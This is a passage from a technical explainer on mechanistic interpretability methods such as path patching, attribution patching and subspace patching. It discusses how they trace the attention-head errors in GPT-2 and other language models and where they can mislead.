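*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace such routes in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The comparison prompt has the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no obvious answer.

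The experimenter chooses a sender, the earlier head whose influence is in question, and a receiver, the later input at which that influence may arrive. Suppose the sender is a head in layer 7 and the receiver is the query of a head in layer 9, both at the last token. The procedure then has four passes:

1. Run the comparison prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store the activations.
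3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output from pass 1 and every other head's output held at its value from pass 2. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Record the query that the receiving head computes from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender back to normal, and overwrite only the receiving head's query with the recorded one. Recompute everything that depends on it and measure the logit difference.

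Pass 3 excludes every route that runs through a third head, because the third head's output cannot change. The sender can reach the query only through the residual stream itself or through MLPs on the way. Pass 4 excludes the sender's other effects on the answer. The receiving head keeps its original keys and values, and all later components respond to its new output as they normally would. If one ignores the rescaling and the MLPs, the two passes together change the query by

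$$\Delta q = W_Q\,(h_{\text{sender}}^{\text{comparison}} - h_{\text{sender}}^{\text{original}}),$$

and each attention score by $\Delta q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The excluded routes can change the conclusion. In the two-dimensional head used earlier, the right token's key is $(2,0)$ and the wrong token's is $(0,2)$. The query is $(2,0)$ in the successful run and $(0,2)$ in the failed run, a difference of $(2,-2)$. Suppose head A supplies $(1.5,\,0)$ of this difference directly, and head P, which reads A's output, supplies the other $(0.5,\,-2)$. Patching A's direct route into the failed run gives a query of $(1.5,\,2)$, and the wrong token still gets 0.67 of the attention. Patching P's route instead gives $(0.5,\,0)$, and the wrong token's share falls to 0.33. P has the larger effect, even if its output differs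 between the runs only because A's does. To discover this dependence, one has to make P the receiver and patch A's output into P's inputs.

Wang and colleagues patched uninformative activations into a successful run, so a large drop in the logit difference indicates an important route. To investigate a mistake, one can instead patch activations from a successful run into the failed one and look for routes where the patch corrects the answer.

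### Tracing the indirect object backwards

GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all of them. Wang and colleagues started at the logits, found the heads that affect them directly, then searched for the heads that affect those, and kept working backward. The table shows the main steps for the sentence about Mary and John. Both numbers in a head's label count from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

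| Receiver | Senders | What the senders contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at the last token | Name Mover Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The name they attend to |
| Queries of the Name Mover Heads | S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Which name and which position to avoid |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads at the second "John" | Duplicate Token Heads 0.1, 3.0 and Induction Heads 5.5, 6.9 | Where the first "John" is |
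| Keys of the Induction Heads just after the first "John" | Previous Token Heads 2.2, 4.11 | That the preceding token was "John" |

The Name Mover Heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through the heads' OV matrices. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the name these heads predict depends on where they attend.

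Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of that choice only in the queries. The values appeared simply to carry names. The researchers also reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably holds little about the task, because the word comes early in the sentence. The causal mask supports this, since the key at the first mention of either name cannot contain information about which name will be repeated. But they did not test the keys, and one would have to do so for an error in a longer text.

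Path patching to the Name Mover Heads' queries identified the four S-Inhibition Heads. Patching all four at once made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". From the last token, the S-Inhibition Heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". They could be passing on the name itself or the place where it first occurred. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones in the same positions removes the information about the name but keeps the information about the place. Swapping the first two names changes only the information about the place, because "John" is still the repeated name but now first occurs where "Mary" was.

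Without the information about the name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the position inverted, it fell to −0.99, and with both inverted, to −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original information and −1 for inverted information, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position also appears to be relative, because adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference at 3.57.

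When both kinds of information are inverted, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", and the Name Mover Heads attend to "John". The heads' weights and input words are unchanged. The error appears in their attention map, but they process the query exactly as they do in a correct run.

The S-Inhibition Heads write about the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get that position from the values they read at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with activations from sentences with altered positions, the drop was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing only the name at the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. Along the traced path, Previous Token Heads affect the keys of the Induction Heads, Induction Heads affect the values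 of the S-Inhibition Heads, and S-Inhibition Heads affect the queries of the Name Mover Heads. A fault at any of these points could cause a Name Mover Head to read "John".

The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that take over when the Name Mover Heads are missing, and reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. The MLPs remain mostly unexamined, although removing only the first one makes the model prefer the wrong name.

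### Sentences that exploit the circuit

If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appear twice before the model answers. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead of "Mary", as a control, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

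The prediction came true, but the circuit does not explain the failures in detail, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand the mechanism. They saw that the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" in these sentences. Path patching had not tested this case, because neither their original sentences nor their comparison sentences repeat both names. They add that someone could have found the failing sentences without knowing the circuit.

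*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) applied path patching to very similar sentences. It found that the same Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads were involved, and that the same heads supplied the S-Inhibition Heads' values. The second "Mary" now feeds into those supplying heads too, but its effect through this route has the opposite sign, because it steers the Name Mover Heads away from the right answer, whereas the second "John" steers them away from "John". The original circuit had 110 connections, and adding ten from the second "Mary" brought its behaviour close to the model's.

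The original circuit, run alone, did better on these sentences than the whole model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the practice of evaluating a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages. That cut off information from the second "Mary" and left the S-Inhibition Heads with little input except from the second "John". A researcher who looked only at the isolated circuit would have seen the heads work well on sentences that mislead the whole model.

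In the whole model, S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John", while Head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues looked for the component that selects between the two names and settled on Previous Token Head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first in the sentence. Head 4.11 also had a strong causal effect, but they ruled it out because it attended to both names equally.

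This last step is weaker than the rest of the trace because it relies on attention patterns to choose between two heads. The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because the model does better when the indirect object comes first. If head 2.2 marks the first name more strongly, the Induction Heads should flag that name as a duplicate more easily, and the S-Inhibition Heads should then suppress the right answer more. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work. Their results are also averages over sentences that the model mostly answers correctly, so they describe how the two names compete, not what goes wrong when the model answers "John".

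### Repairing the Colored Objects task from upstream

Merullo and colleagues used path patching on actual errors. Each prompt in their Colored Objects task contains one solved example, a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one object. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but about half of its 1,000 answers were wrong.

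The errors appear at the mover heads, which copy a colour into the answer just as the Name Mover Heads copy a name. Path patching to their queries pointed to three heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, that bring information about the requested object to the last token. In the indirect-object task, this larger model instead uses inhibition heads to steer its mover heads. In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Patching other activations into them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so their normal activations slightly reduce it.

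Merullo and colleagues then made these heads behave as they do in the other task. At the last token, they forced inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 to put half their attention on each wrong colour. They did the same with head 19.1, a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. For example, if the answer was blue, all four heads attended to "black" and "yellow".

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
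|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

None of the previously correct answers became wrong. The gain from head 19.1 is weak evidence about the mover heads, because that head lowers the wrong colours' logits itself. The gain from the inhibition heads is more relevant, and Merullo and colleagues checked that it arose through the same mechanism as in the indirect-object circuit. Among the examples the model had already solved, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The correction in layers 12 and 13 changed where heads in later layers attended. Head 12.3 also affects the logits directly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

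The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads should attend to. The repair shows that a correct signal from these heads would be enough in most cases, but Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had no way to compute that signal in time. The order of the layers makes this plausible. Head 12.15, which helps to identify the requested object, is in the same layer as inhibition head 12.3. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so 12.3 cannot use 12.15's output. Heads 13.4 and 13.13 are one layer later, so they could use it.

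Some errors may originate in the head where they appear. Mover head 19.15 attends too readily to "brown" and promotes it as the answer, even when the word appears only in the solved example. Merullo and colleagues attribute a large portion of the errors to this head. However, the evidence that the head itself is at fault comes from its attention and output, not from a test of its inputs.

### Isolating whole paths and token positions

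Path patching controls how a change reaches the receiver but not where it goes afterwards. In the fourth pass, every later component can respond to the receiver's new output, so the result combines all routes from the receiver to the answer. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate one complete path from the input to the logits. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, they calculate the change in each component's output in turn:

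$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

Here $x$ is a component's normal input, $x'_a$ is the first component's input in the comparison run, and $f$ is the function the component computes. Each later component responds only to the change from the one before it. The last change, $\Delta_c$, goes directly into the residual stream before the logits, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

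The number of paths grows exponentially with model depth. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect is large enough. On the indirect-object task, they recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. On a public benchmark for such methods, the version with comparison prompts scored 2.24 for GPT-2 small, close to the best result of 2.30. For the newer Qwen2.5, it scored 0.35, hardly better than the 0.28 for random choice. They suspect their search covers too few of the paths in a deeper model.

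Testing one path at a time can also hide faults that occur together. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a wrong query and a wrong key, restoring either one alone made the attention worse. If the two corrections arrive by different paths, neither path will look useful when tested separately.

A second refinement concerns token positions. Automatic methods often give a connection between two components a single score, summed over all positions in the text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that a connection with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another then appears to have no effect. The sentences with two repeated names contain this kind of conflict, because the same heads help the model at the second "John" and harm it at the second "Mary". Summing can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions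 above one with a large effect at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the indirect-object task. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. Overrating small, widespread effects changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position, with distinct connections for queries, keys and values. Suppose one wants to know how much the key at "visual" matters to a head at the end of the prompt. The method puts the comparison run's key at that one position, recomputes the softmax and obtains a new head output $z^*$. It then estimates the effect on the answer from a gradient:

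$$\text{effect} \approx (z^* - z)^\top \nabla_z M,$$

where $z$ is the head's normal output and $M$ is the measure of interest, such as the logit difference. The change inside the head is exact, and only the consequences after it are approximate. This avoids a separate run of the whole model for every connection, at the cost of errors when later components respond to the change in a strongly non-linear way.

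Positions are hard to compare between prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of roles that spans of text can fill. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" fills the same role with more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each role, then averages over prompts. On a task of completing such dates, position-aware circuits had far fewer connections than ordinary ones and matched the model about as well. For a conversation like the one about learning styles, a schema could separate the first mention of "visual" from the later message that calls it an earlier choice, although both contain the word.

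### A diagnostic sequence for a head that reads the wrong token

These methods can be run as a sequence of tests. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt in the running example attends to "visual" when it should attend to "reading".

1. Test whether the head's attention matters. One can move the weight from "visual" to "reading" or remove the head altogether. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues removed the heads that promoted outdated values. This corrected 38.4% of the wrong answers in a separate set of examples, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. Blocking attention to a single token is harder to interpret, because the softmax gives the freed weight to other tokens, and the answer may change because of what the head reads instead.

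2. Separate the attention pattern from the values. Keep the failed run's weights and insert the successful run's values, then do the reverse. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the recovery came mostly through the queries and keys.

3. Separate the query from the keys. Restore each alone and then both together, since two faults can hide each other. A sharper version is to create the fault deliberately. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, the experimenters disrupted the early layers' preparation of a token before they restored single inputs inside the later attention layer that reads it. The large recovery from the key therefore ties a known upstream disturbance to one particular input.

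4. Patch earlier components into the responsible input. For a faulty query, the candidates are the heads and MLPs that wrote to the last token. For a faulty key, they are those that wrote to the position the head reads. Guo and colleagues replaced selected inputs to the key of a single head and recovered 75% of the gap between failed and successful runs. Random inputs from the same layers recovered 6%.

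5. Repeat the process upstream. The strongest sender becomes the next receiver, with its own query, keys and values to test. It helps to find out what information each route carries. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes such a test on a transformer that computes two-digit answers from three inputs. The experimenters replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read at one token, and kept the queries and the rest of the run unchanged. The replacements came from prompts that differed in only one of the three inputs, so a switch to the other prompt's answer identifies the input whose information travels along that route.

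6. Compare every result with random components from the same layers. A change at a given depth may disturb the answer regardless of which head it affects. Gandikota and colleagues therefore replaced each selected head with a random one from its own layer that was not in the selected set. The final test also needs fresh prompts, because a search through hundreds of heads will always turn up some that seem important on the prompts used to choose them.

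Patching alone cannot show where to stop tracing an error back. Both runs use the same weights, so every difference between them can be traced back towards the prompt, even past a component that received adequate inputs and processed them incorrectly.

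## How the comparison prompt and the model's own compensation can mislead, 2023 onwards

Any difference between two runs of the same model originates in a word that the experimenter changed in the prompt, because each component always computes the same output from the same input.

Patching therefore finds what carries the difference from those words to the answer. It shows how each component behaves on various inputs, but not what the component should have done with them, and naming an origin requires that standard too. (Patching weights instead of activations at least allows the component itself to differ.)

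*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which whether an attention head failed depends on what its job is taken to be. A newspaper article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", a small two-layer model predicts "Folk", because its induction heads continue the earlier sequence. When the researchers disrupted some of the paths through one of these heads, the prediction of "Jazz" improved. The head failed if its job is to help predict the next word in this article, but no step failed if its job is to continue repeated sequences.

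### One error with two culprits

To patch the running example, the experimenter needs a similar prompt that produces "reading" instead of "visual". One way to write it is to edit the first message so that "visual" no longer refers to a learning style, much as Guo and colleagues renamed a variable. Another is to reword only the final question, for instance to "Which learning style do I prefer now?" Suppose both edits work.

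Take a two-dimensional head whose first coordinate stands for "learning style" and whose second stands for "current". In the failed run,

$$q = (2,1), \qquad k_{\text{visual}} = (3,0), \qquad k_{\text{reading}} = (2,1).$$

"Visual" scores 6 and "reading" scores 5 before scaling, so "visual" gets 0.67 of the attention. Suppose editing the first message changes $k_{\text{visual}}$ to $(1,0)$ and rewording the question changes $q$ to $(2,4)$.

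| Comparison prompt | Weight on "visual" after restoring the query | Weight on "visual" after restoring the keys |
|---|---|---|
| First message edited | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Question reworded | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The key looks responsible with the first prompt and the query with the second, even though every activation in the failed run is the same in both experiments. In the second row, the keys cannot have any effect because the question comes last, and the causal mask guarantees that all earlier positions have identical vectors in the failed run and the comparison run. The first row is a simplification, because editing an early message would probably change the query a little too.

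The first experiment attributes the error entirely to the key at "visual", although the causal mask means the error can't originate there. It also doesn't detect that the query's component for something "current" is weak, because that component is equally weak in both runs.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that deal with the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. In the sentence where John gives Mary a drink, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" traces which name is the indirect object and where it is, while replacing it with "Alice" traces whether any name repeats. They recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

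### Path patching as a test of a stated hypothesis

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for important heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted it to test a claim, stated in advance, about which paths from input to output matter for some behaviour on some set of prompts. The experimenter sends the original prompt along the paths claimed to matter and a comparison prompt along all the others. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

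This requires a separate copy of the input for each path. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to a running sum has four paths:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. To test whether the second layer relies on the first, one changes only $x_3$. The score compares the average change in the output with the change that results from replacing the input on every path:

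$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the unlisted paths replaced}}{\text{average change with all paths replaced}}.$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to the standard account of induction heads on ordinary web text. In that account, the query and the value come straight from the tokens, and the key comes from a previous-token head. These paths explained 28.2% of the effect, where 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%. Including one head's tendency to repeat earlier words that are generally likely to recur brought it to 73.5%. So someone who traces a faulty induction match only to the previous-token head may overlook several other routes into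 the same query and key.

They also compared two kinds of disturbance in GPT-2 small, using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. The researchers either added random noise to a head's input or replaced the number with another valid one. Without intervention, the probability of a numerical continuation was 88.1%.

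| Heads affected | Probability of a number with noise | Probability of a number after patching in another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Noise removes both which number it is and the fact that it is a number, while substituting another valid number changes only which number it is. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seem to help the model recognize that it is a number, so they matter under noise but hardly at all when another number is substituted. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, and the drops for single heads are only four to six points. But the last row of the table leaves little doubt that the two methods measure different things.

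A hypothesis can also pass this test while omitting real causes. If five identical heads decided an answer by majority vote, a list of any three would score perfectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar example to explain that the test measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete.

### Restoring a failed run and damaging a successful one

Redundancy of this kind also affects ordinary patching, and the effect depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the familiar case, in which two components must both be right, with a circuit in which either is enough. Suppose both components are wrong in the failed run and right in the successful one.

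| Circuit | Restoring one component in the failed run | Damaging one component in the successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either enough (OR) | Repairs the answer | No effect |

A query and a key that must match can behave like a circuit that needs both of its parts, and two heads that copy the same word can behave like a circuit that needs only one. Each direction of patching misses one of these two kinds of circuit.

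With a real error, a researcher doesn't know in advance how many components are wrong. In the AND circuit, a researcher who patches two faulty components one at a time may conclude that neither is at fault. In the OR circuit, patching either component repairs the answer, so each looks like the cause, although the error occurred only because both had failed.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends intervening in both directions and searching over sets of components. Testing every set is impossible in a large model, so the practical option is a greedy search that adds one component at a time. Mueller concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated this exact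 kind of redundancy in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

### Why a chain of tested links may not hold

Tracing an error upstream also assumes that if head A changes head B, and head B changes the answer, then A changes the answer. Mueller argues that this often fails in neural networks. In his example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

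Something similar happens in a model if A alters B's query and also triggers a later component that cancels B's new output. Both links show an effect when tested separately, yet patching A leaves the answer unchanged. Inferring that A affects the answer is safer when everything A contributes must pass through B. The whole residual stream after a layer is such a bottleneck, but a single head rarely is. Mueller therefore advises reading each connection in a traced circuit as a local result. To check the full effect, one can patch the first component again after a trace and measure the final answer.

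Measuring only the final answer can also end a trace too early. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. The circuit consists of features, which are directions in the activations that a separate tool has identified as interpretable. One feature, in layer 3's attention, promotes the next item in a sequence. It had no incoming connections, so the computation seemed to begin there.

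Mueller then ran the same method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed earlier features for individual numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2. The original analysis had kept only features with a large enough effect on the output. Similarly, when a head attends to the wrong word, one can measure what changes its attention to that word as well as what changes the answer.

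### Backup heads

Redundant components can also have little effect until another component fails. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They repeated the path patching on the altered model, selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads.

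Before the removal, four of these eight heads closely resembled the Name Mover Heads. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model has these replacements because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards a model for having backups, but they did not test this explanation.

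Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can. Removing a backup head from the intact model may have little effect, because it contributes only once the main head is gone.

Compensation is not always so complete. In a later study, researchers named this behaviour the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that other components made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution. At that rate, if a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference is removed, the others add 1.4, so the measured loss is 0.6 and the head seems less than a third as important as it was. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the remaining 0.3 of the contribution large enough to notice in most cases. The 5% in Wang and colleagues'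 experiment is not directly comparable, because it is a share of the whole logit difference, not of the removed heads' contribution.

Freezing the other heads, as path patching does, solves part of this problem. If the later heads keep their outputs from the original run, they cannot compensate, and removing the head causes the full drop of 2.0. That figure is the head's direct contribution in the intact model. It does not predict what happens when the head fails, because the later heads would then compensate. It also does not identify the backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found only by removing the main heads first.

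The freezing is also incomplete, because the MLPs and everything after the receiving head can still react. A backup in a later layer can therefore make up for the patch's effect on that head. Freezing doesn't help when two heads are each sufficient at the same time, because holding the second at its correct value hides the effect of the first.

Even a circuit that includes the backups may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested theirs by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed several kinds of heads and had no obvious interpretation.

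All these experiments removed heads. In a natural error, the head is still there but attends to the wrong word, and it is unclear whether that also triggers the backup heads.

### Gradient shortcuts and the saturated softmax

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates every effect from a gradient:

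$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a M.$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the run under study, $a'$ is its replacement, and $M$ is the measure, such as the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, which can be badly wrong for queries and keys.

If a head chooses between two tokens and the wrong one leads by a score of 6, the wrong token's attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-6}) = 0.998$, and the slope of the curve at that point is only about 0.0025. If the right query would change the lead to −2, the weight would fall to 0.12, a change of 0.88. The gradient predicts a change of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 45 times too small. The gradient becomes less useful for finding the query or key responsible for the error as the head attends more firmly to the wrong token.

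Kramár and colleagues correct this in a version called AtP\*. They combine the new query with the original keys, compute the resulting attention weights exactly, and use the gradient only for what comes after:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{query}} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A)^\top \nabla_A M.$$

The correction treats each key in the same way, adding up its effects on all the queries that can attend to it. The position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues does the same. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two additional forward passes. On prompts about cities in Pythia-12B, the ordinary method missed many queries and keys with large effects, and the corrected method missed far fewer.

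A second error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a true total of +0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is almost exactly zero. Backup heads can produce this pattern because their response offsets the direct effect of losing the main head. AtP\* also computes estimates with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, so that at least some of them avoid the cancellation. It then averages their absolute values. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

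After these corrections, the estimate still treats the rest of the network as linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error that results. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

They find that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the change, and little from the curvature at the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

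Zhang and Wang's method adds the second-order term, which takes one more backward pass. It can also divide a large change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
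| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot. The errors on factual questions remained large throughout, so exact patching is still needed to confirm a result on those tasks.

A second-order term that is large relative to the first estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. In GPT-2, head 4.11 ranks 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moves it to 12th. The term's relative size for this head was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the seriously wrong estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third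 of those had seriously wrong estimates.

Zhang and Wang present AtP\* as a local correction that misses the main source of error. But they did not include AtP\* in their comparison, and they tested local corrections with a different formula, on neurons. AtP\* corrects for the softmax directly after the query and key, while the second-order term covers everything further downstream. For a head that firmly attends to the wrong token, the AtP\* correction probably matters more than the second-order term.

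### Patching a single direction

A head's output or an MLP's activations usually hold several kinds of information, so researchers also patch single directions. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $c$ and $c'$ are the amounts of $v$ in the original activation $a$ and in the other run, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (c' - c)\,v.$$

Such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model never normally uses. Take a toy network that receives $x$, which is 1 or −1, and returns it. Its three hidden neurons hold $(x, x, 0)$, and the output is their sum with weights $(1, 0, 2)$. Only the first neuron contributes to the output. The second also holds $x$, but its weight is 0. The third could affect the output, but its value is always 0.

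Patching the direction that combines the second and third neurons equally, from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = 1$, changes the hidden values from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. This is the other run's answer, although the patch left the first neuron, which normally carries the answer, unchanged. Patching the second and third neurons completely gives $(1, -1, 0)$, and the output stays at 1. So patching part of a component can have a large effect even when patching the whole component has none.

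The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. An MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads but is not part of the known circuit. Copying all of the MLP's activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order raises the logit difference by about 0.4. Yet copying only a single direction in those activations, found by an automatic search, can lower it by about 1.3. Searches also find effective directions in MLPs with random weights, so the result seems to depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything it has learned.

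One reply is that "illusion" is the wrong word, because the conclusion depends on the choice of axes. One can describe the toy network's hidden values just as accurately with three other perpendicular directions: $(0,1,1)$, $(2,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,-1)$. The normal activation is then $x/2$ times the sum of the first two. The second has no effect on the output and the third is always zero, so the entire answer passes through $(0,1,1)$, the supposedly illusory direction.

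The reply is correct about the toy network. We would need a reason to treat the individual neurons as the real units before preferring the first description. In GPT-2 there is at least some reason to treat heads and MLPs as separate units, because they are in different places and perform different operations. Describing the layer 8 MLP and the S-Inhibition Heads as one unit would remove the illusion, but we could then no longer ask which of them supplies the signal.

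Searching for the direction that represents "latest" in a head's query carries the same risk. In GPT-2 small, the query matrix reduces a residual stream of 768 entries to 64, so at least 704 independent directions in the stream have no effect on a given head's query. Some of them may still vary with which message is the latest. If one of these is combined with a direction that the head does read but that earlier layers never use, patching along the combined direction could repair the head's attention in every test. Before treating such a direction as the missing signal, one should check whether, without patching, earlier components write along the part of it that the head reads.

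## Explaining an attention score from the features that produced it, 2024 onwards

Researchers can calculate how much each part of a head's inputs contributed to its attention score in an ordinary run, without searching for a direction that changes the head's attention or using a comparison prompt. The calculation includes only what earlier components actually wrote. Several groups have developed versions of this method since 2024.

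Anthropic researchers needed to explain attention scores in terms of features to fill a gap in their earlier work. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence each other and the answer on a single prompt. They froze the attention patterns at their original values to keep these influences linear. The graphs therefore show what the heads copied between tokens, but not why the heads read those tokens.

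Ameisen and colleagues wrote that that omission left the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not show the important step, which is the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". If a head had copied the wrong name, the graph could not have shown whether the query or a key was responsible.

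### Multiplying out the score

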